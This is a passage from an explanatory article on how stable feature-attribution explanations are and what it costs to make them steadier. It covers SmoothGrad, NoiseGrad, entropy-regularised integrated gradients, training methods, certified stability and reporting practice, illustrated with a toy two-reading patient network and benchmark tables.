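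Much of this fragility comes from the cut-off between included and excluded components. Suppose a circuit has room for only one of two components, whose true average effects are 0.30 and 0.28, each with a standard deviation of 0.4 across prompts. If their effects vary independently, the difference between their averages over 100 prompts has a standard error of 0.057, so the weaker component would be included instead of the stronger one in about 36% of experiments.

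This instability arises without any retraining, since only the prompts or the settings change. Méloux and colleagues recommend that researchers routinely report how stable their circuits are. Repeating the search on resampled prompts would show which components appear nearly every time and which were only narrowly selected.

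## Can explanations be made more stable, and at what cost?

Generating an explanation repeatedly shows how much it varies but doesn't make it more stable. Researchers have tried averaging many explanations, changing the attribution formula, training models whose gradients change less abruptly, and proving that a result holds within a stated range. Each approach requires more computation or reduces accuracy or faithfulness.

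### Averaging over noisy inputs

*SmoothGrad* (Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues, 2017) starts from the observation that a network's slopes can change sharply over tiny distances, and argues that a local average means more than the slope at one point. The method adds random noise to the input, computes the gradient, repeats this n times and averages the results:

SG(x) = (1/n) Σ ∇f(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is a new draw of normally distributed noise with standard deviation σ.

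As the number of noisy copies grows, SmoothGrad's average approaches the gradient of a different model, f_σ, which blurs f by averaging f(x + ε) over all possible noise ε. This is because the slope of an average equals the average of the slopes. The result no longer holds if the absolute values of the gradients are averaged instead. For f(x) = |x| at x = 0, half the noisy copies have a slope of −1 and half have a slope of 1. The signed average is 0, which matches the slope of f_σ there, but the average absolute slope is 1.

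For the larger-reading network, suppose the noise on each reading has a standard deviation of 0.1. The gradient of a noisy copy is (1, 0) if the first reading is larger and (0, 1) if the second is. As in the LIME example, patient A's first reading stays ahead in 53% of copies. Averaging these gradients gives an explanation of about (0.53, 0.47) at A and (0.47, 0.53) at B. The importance no longer jumps from one reading to the other, and the Lipschitz ratio falls from 100 to 5.6, but the readings' order of importance still reverses between A and B.

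The blurred model's output also differs from the real model's, at about 1.05 instead of 1.00 for both patients. Adding noise to two readings raises their maximum on average, because the reading that gets the higher noise is more likely to be the larger one.

SmoothGrad's attributions also vary from run to run, unlike those from plain gradients. With 50 copies, each attribution at A has a standard error of 0.07, and about 29% of runs rank the second reading first.

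The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes the trade-off as slightly less precise local attributions for much clearer maps. The review *Gradient based Feature Attribution in Explainable AI* (2024) cites a less favourable conclusion by Seo and colleagues, that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient of the prediction function. Their conclusion is compatible with the calculation above if it refers to the real model, whose gradient stays as jagged as before.

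### Averaging over noisy models

NoiseGrad adds noise to the model's parameters rather than to the input. It makes many slightly different copies of the model, explains the original input with each copy, and averages the explanations, according to BIFOLD, a research institute in Berlin. FusionGrad adds noise to both the input and the parameters.

Noise in the weights can have similar effects to noise in the readings. In the larger-reading network, the unit ReLU(x1 − x2) multiplies the readings by the weights 1 and −1. If each weight has noise with a standard deviation of 0.1, the unit is on in 53% of the copies at A, the same share as with noisy readings. The average gradient is about (0.56, 0.50) at A and (0.50, 0.56) at B, and the average output is again 1.05.

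BIFOLD reports that NoiseGrad and FusionGrad made explanations more robust and better at locating objects. But these methods average explanations over noisy copies of a model, so the result describes a group of altered models that nobody trained or uses. The copies also can't replace an ensemble of retrained models, because they all stay close to the result of a single training run.

### Entropy-regularised integrated gradients

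Myana, Jha and Wu (2026), in *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution*, propose a variant called ERIG, which needs no random noise. Like integrated gradients, it follows a path from a baseline to the input. At each step, it divides the change in the score among the features using the weights

wᵢ = exp(gᵢ² / τ) / Σⱼ exp(gⱼ² / τ)

where gᵢ is the gradient for feature i. This is the softmax formula with squared gradients in place of token scores, and τ acts like a temperature. A large τ makes the weights almost equal, so changes in the gradient hardly affect them.

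Along the path to patient A, the gradient is always (1, 0). With τ = 3, the value used in most of the experiments, the weights are 0.58 and 0.42, and the attributions are (0.58, 0.42). For patient B, the attributions are (0.42, 0.58). Integrated gradients gave (1.00, 0) for patient A and (0, 1.00) for patient B.

The table compares the methods on ImageNet images. The insertion score measures how quickly the model's confidence rises as pixels are revealed in order of attributed importance, and the deletion score measures how quickly it falls as they are removed in that order. A faithful ranking has high insertion and low deletion scores. The relative measure divides the percentage change in the explanation by the percentage change in the input.

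| Network and method | Insertion | Deletion | Maximum sensitivity | Relative sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet101, integrated gradients | 0.40 | 0.39 | 0.69 | 30.3 |
| ResNet101, SmoothGrad | 0.18 | 0.51 | 0.14 | 102.3 |
| ResNet101, ERIG | 0.49 | 0.33 | 0.00009 | 1.1 |
| ViT-Base, integrated gradients | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.47 | 20.6 |
| ViT-Base, SmoothGrad | 0.37 | 0.80 | 0.05 | 12.5 |
| ViT-Base, ERIG | 0.69 | 0.49 | 0.0003 | 4.9 |

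SmoothGrad was steadier than integrated gradients by the absolute measure, but its rankings were less faithful. On all six networks, it had the lowest insertion score of the six methods tested. Some of this gap may come from the difference between plain and integrated gradients rather than from smoothing. The experiment cannot separate the two effects because it did not include plain gradients without smoothing.

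How much ERIG improves stability depends heavily on the measure. On ResNet101, it reduced the maximum sensitivity of integrated gradients about 8,000-fold but the relative sensitivity only 28-fold. On ViT-Base, the reductions were about 1,600-fold and 4-fold. Much of this difference arises because ERIG gives features nearly equal weights, and it approaches exactly equal weights as τ grows. If a score change of 1 is spread evenly over the 150,528 numbers in an image, the vector of attributions has a Euclidean length of only 0.0026, so it can't change much in absolute terms.

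The insertion and deletion scores don't measure this flattening because they use only the order of the pixels. At each step of the path, the features' weights have the same order as their squared gradients, even when the weights are nearly equal. An older method that weights features directly by squared gradients had almost the same insertion score as ERIG on ResNet101, 0.492 against 0.489.

Squaring also discards the gradient's sign. For f = x1 − x2 at (2, 1), with a baseline of zero, integrated gradients give (2, −1). ERIG gives (0.5, 0.5) for every τ, although the second feature lowered the score. ERIG may therefore help find the important region of a photograph, but it is unsuitable for telling a loan applicant which features counted against her.

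### Training models with steadier explanations

Another approach is to change the model so that its gradient varies less. Mehrpanah, Gamba and Azizpour (2026) compared several ways to do this on Imagenette in *Improving Adversarial Robustness of Attribution via Implicit Regularization*. They searched for the small input change that most altered the gradient's direction while changing the output little. The sensitivity in the table is the resulting score, with a maximum of about 2.

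| Training method | ResNet50 accuracy | ResNet50 sensitivity | ViT-B/16 accuracy | ViT-B/16 sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 77% | 0.61 | 67% | 0.11 |
| Smoother activations from the start | 75% | 0.10 | 63% | 0.07 |
| Smoother activations after training | 10% | 0.00 | 59% | 0.06 |
| Curvature penalty | 84% | 0.11 | 74% | 0.08 |
| Adversarial training | 78% | 0.21 | 68% | 0.08 |
| Sharpness-aware minimisation | 79% | 0.30 | 66% | 0.10 |
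| Implicit regularisation | 83% | 0.10 | 73% | 0.07 |

Replacing ReLU with a smoother activation function, such as softplus, can make explanations more stable. In a trained ResNet50, this change made explanations perfectly stable but reduced accuracy to 10%, which is chance level with ten categories. A developer could keep the original network for predictions and use the softplus copy only for explanations. Accuracy would then be unchanged, but the explanations would describe the copy rather than the network making the predictions.

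The curvature penalty in this experiment adds the squared size of the input gradient to the error that training minimises. It gave the highest accuracy but took about four times as long as standard training. Adversarial training helped less on ResNet50. It didn't reduce accuracy here, although it usually does, as with the 11-point loss on CIFAR-10. Sharpness-aware minimisation looks for parameters whose error stays low when they change slightly.

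Implicit regularisation uses only a larger learning rate, the number that sets the size of each training step, rather than an added penalty. Suppose the error near a solution is ½hw², where w is the distance from the solution and h is the curvature. A step with learning rate η changes w to (1 − ηh)w, which shrinks only if h is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, training can settle where the curvature is below 20, but with a rate of 0.2 the curvature must be below 10. Larger steps therefore push training towards flatter solutions.

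This argument concerns curvature with respect to the parameters, whereas explanations depend on curvature with respect to the input. Mehrpanah and colleagues prove that, under certain conditions, reducing parameter curvature also reduces input curvature. One is that training has almost converged. Another restricts how the strength of signals inside the network changes with the learning rate, and real training may not satisfy this second condition.

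Implicit regularisation seems to involve no trade-off in this table, since accuracy rose by six points on both networks. But on ResNet50 the method differs from standard training only in its learning rate, so the baseline's rate was probably too low for the task. A developer who has already tuned the learning rate for accuracy may gain little from the method. The experiments trained small-scale models from scratch, so they don't show whether the method helps with large pretrained models.

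The benefit generally did not extend to explanations based on attention weights, which record how much a transformer uses each part of the input. A larger learning rate concentrates these weights on fewer parts, and concentrated weights can shift more when the input changes. Changing the attention formula restored the benefit, but this requires training a new model.

Stability under larger changes, such as flipping or rotating a photograph, needs a different definition. The explanation should move with the image, so if the evidence for "dog" is on the left, it should be on the right after a horizontal flip. *Consistent Evidence, Robust Recognition* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2026) trains models to behave this way. The software divides an image into regions and repeatedly selects the one that best supports the prediction, until the selected regions alone give the predicted category a score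 of 0.7. It then transforms the image and trains the model so that the corresponding regions rank first in the same order and again reach 0.7.

On ImageNet-100, this training raised the stability score of a ViT-B/16 transformer from 0.14 to 0.27, while accuracy fell from 93.60% to 93.32%. The insertion score rose from 0.45 to 0.68, and the deletion score fell from 0.14 to 0.05. Two older methods, which make gradient-based maps agree with each other, reduced accuracy by 1.0 to 1.7 points without improving stability. In a separate timing test, the new method took 5.4 hours per pass through the ImageNet training data, compared with 2.6 hours for ordinary training.

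These gains reflect real changes in the model, but not all of them show that its explanations became more faithful. Training rewards the model for being confident when it is given only a few regions of an image, which is close to what the insertion score measures. The stability score also penalises large regions, and on ImageNet the explanations shrank from 55% of the image to 31%, so part of the increase in that score may come from their smaller size. With a gradient-based explanation method that the training did not use, the model located objects about as well as before.

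### Certified stability

Tests with random or worst-case changes can miss a harmful change. A certificate proves that no change within a stated range can alter the result, but certificates differ in which result they cover.

Anani, Lorenz and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing*, certify the explanation itself. They label each pixel "important" if its attribution is in the top K% and "unimportant" otherwise. They then add noise with standard deviation σ to the image many times and count the labels. If a pixel gets the same label in more than a share τ of the noisy copies, its majority label can't change when the image moves by less than

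R = σ Φ⁻¹(τ)

where Φ⁻¹ converts a probability into a number of standard deviations. Otherwise the method gives no verdict on the pixel. Because the software can only sample the noise, the guarantee also has a small chance of error, set to 0.1% in the experiments.

For the larger-reading network, with σ = 0.1 and τ = 0.75, a reading counts as important if it has the larger gradient. For patient A, the first reading is important in only 53% of the noisy copies, so the method cannot certify whether it is important. For a patient with readings of 1.00 and 0.80, the first reading is important in 92% of copies, and the certificate covers any change shorter than 0.1 × 0.674 = 0.067. The certificate is correct but conservative, because it takes a change of at least 0.141 to make the two readings equal.

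For ImageNet, the standard settings were σ = 0.15 and τ = 0.75, which give a range of 0.10, measured as the straight-line length of the change across the whole image. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, a change of 0.10 spread evenly over 150,528 numbers alters each by 0.00026, far less than one step on the usual scale from 0 to 255. The attacks by Ghorbani and colleagues moved each pixel value by up to 8 steps, a total length of up to about 12, which is about 120 times the change these certificates cover.

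Even within this range, plain gradients and integrated gradients received verdicts on almost no pixels when computed for the input pixels. The two best methods were LRP, which passes the score backwards through the network by fixed rules, and RISE, which covers random parts of the image and averages the results. Gradients computed at a late layer received verdicts on many pixels, but only because they had the constant-explanation problem again: they produced nearly the same grid pattern for every image and located objects no better than chance.

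*Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions with Multiplicative Smoothing*, by Xue, Alur and Wong (2023), treats an explanation as a selection of features, such as the top 25%. Its certificate guarantees that a model given only the selected features will keep the same predicted label if it is then given up to r others. It doesn't guarantee that a slightly different image would have the same selection.

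To obtain this guarantee, Xue and colleagues replace the model with an average over randomly masked inputs, in which each feature remains with probability λ. Revealing one more feature affects only the masks that keep it, so it changes each category's average probability by at most λ. Revealing r features can therefore narrow the gap between the two leading categories by at most 2λr. If their probabilities are p₁ and p₂, the label is safe as long as r is below

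(p₁ − p₂) / (2λ)

The gap can't exceed 1, so the range can't exceed 1/(2λ). Each image in the experiments had 64 patches, and the largest possible range was one patch for λ = 1/2, two for λ = 1/4 and four for λ = 1/8. With λ = 1/8, an explanation of 16 patches leaves the model only two visible patches on average, so the stronger guarantee comes with lower accuracy, especially for ResNet50. The averaged model also needs 64 runs for each prediction in the standard set-up. Attempts to find a harmful addition suggested that the true range often covered up to half of the image, far more than the certificates guarantee.

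Jin, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Stability Guarantees for Feature Attributions*, avoid the averaged model by making a weaker claim. They estimate the share of all possible additions of up to r features that leave the prediction unchanged. To estimate this share to within ε, with a probability of error of at most δ, they need

N ≥ ln(2/δ) / (2ε²)

random additions. With ε and δ both equal to 0.1, that is 150 runs of the original model, whatever the number of features. In one of their examples, a model recognised a loggerhead sea turtle from the patches that LIME selected but answered "coral reef" when it saw three more.

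This method gives useful results for much larger additions, including some that reveal 100 of an image's 196 patches. But a high stability rate doesn't rule out a harmful addition. Suppose an explanation selects 49 of the 196 patches, and revealing one particular additional patch changes the label. Of the 148 possible additions of at most one patch (including none), 147 leave the label unchanged. The stability rate is therefore 99.3%, but an attacker can still change the label by revealing that one patch.

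Jin and colleagues also offer a certificate for "hard" stability, which requires every sampled addition to leave the label unchanged. It needs only 22 samples for the same ε and δ. In this example, all 22 would be harmless 86% of the time. The certificate would still be correct, because it only limits the share of harmful additions to 10%, but the word "hard" suggests a stronger guarantee.

Certificates can also help expose an attack. *EnsembleSHAP* (2026) concerns models that combine votes, each based on a random group of features. An attacker who alters a few features can change only the votes from groups that contain them. If the attack changes the predicted label, the method guarantees that the features it ranks as most important include at least a certain number of the altered ones.

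### Does a steadier explanation describe the right model?

The main objection to smoothing is that the explanation may describe a different model from the one in use. For patient A, the SmoothGrad explanation implies that raising the second reading by 0.005 would raise the score by about 0.0024, but the real score would not change. The unstable gradient is more useful to someone who wants to know how the deployed network treats this exact input.

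The reply is that people rarely care about one exact input. *Towards the Unification and Robustness of Perturbation and Gradient Based Explanations* (2021) argues, like the original SmoothGrad paper, that the gradient at one point is less meaningful than the average gradient over nearby points. This argument is convincing for the two patients if the laboratory's measurement errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, because 0.53 and 0.47 are then approximately the probabilities that each reading is truly the larger. A doctor can use those probabilities, and they describe the real network applied to uncertain readings.

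The reply works only if the noise matches a real uncertainty. If the errors were 0.01, the attributions would be 0.76 and 0.24, so values of 0.53 and 0.47 would understate the first reading's importance. People often choose the noise level because it makes the picture clearer, and then the explanation doesn't reflect a real uncertainty. Adding noise separately to each pixel may also produce images that no camera would record.

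The objection doesn't apply if the smoothed or retrained model also makes the decisions, as it does with multiplicative smoothing and the training methods. These methods then lower accuracy or require more computation, which an organisation can measure. If the original model still makes the decisions, a simple check is to make the changes that interest the user, run that model, and compare the results with what the explanation predicted.

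### What to report

Sarpong and Commey argue that a heat map or ranking should come with the assumptions behind it, including the reference input, how the method treats absent features, and the distribution of any noise. A report also needs enough information for readers to judge whether another run would give the same result. The table shows what such a report could look like for patient A, using the results expected on average.

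| Item | Example for patient A |
|---|---|
| Model and output explained | The larger-reading network's score of 1.00 |
| Method and settings | SmoothGrad, 50 noisy copies per run, noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 |
| Runs and seeds | 10 runs, with seeds 1 to 10 |
| Average attributions | 0.53 and 0.47 |
| Spread | Standard deviation of 0.07 between runs |
| Ties | The readings are tied, because their gap of 0.06 is below 1.96 standard errors (0.09) |
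| Difference from the real model | The blurred model's score is 1.05 |

With the seed, someone else can reproduce the numbers, but results from a single seed don't show how much the numbers vary across seeds. Similarly, caching sampled answers makes an explanation consistent, but the explanation still depends on which answers were sampled. More runs give a better estimate of the variation across seeds. If the results are roughly normally distributed, a standard deviation from three runs is typically off by about 50%, and one from ten runs by about 24%.

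The settings for a language model should include the temperature and the exact answer being explained. The settings for a certificate should include the size of the range, the probability of error, and whether the guarantee covers the explanation or only the prediction.
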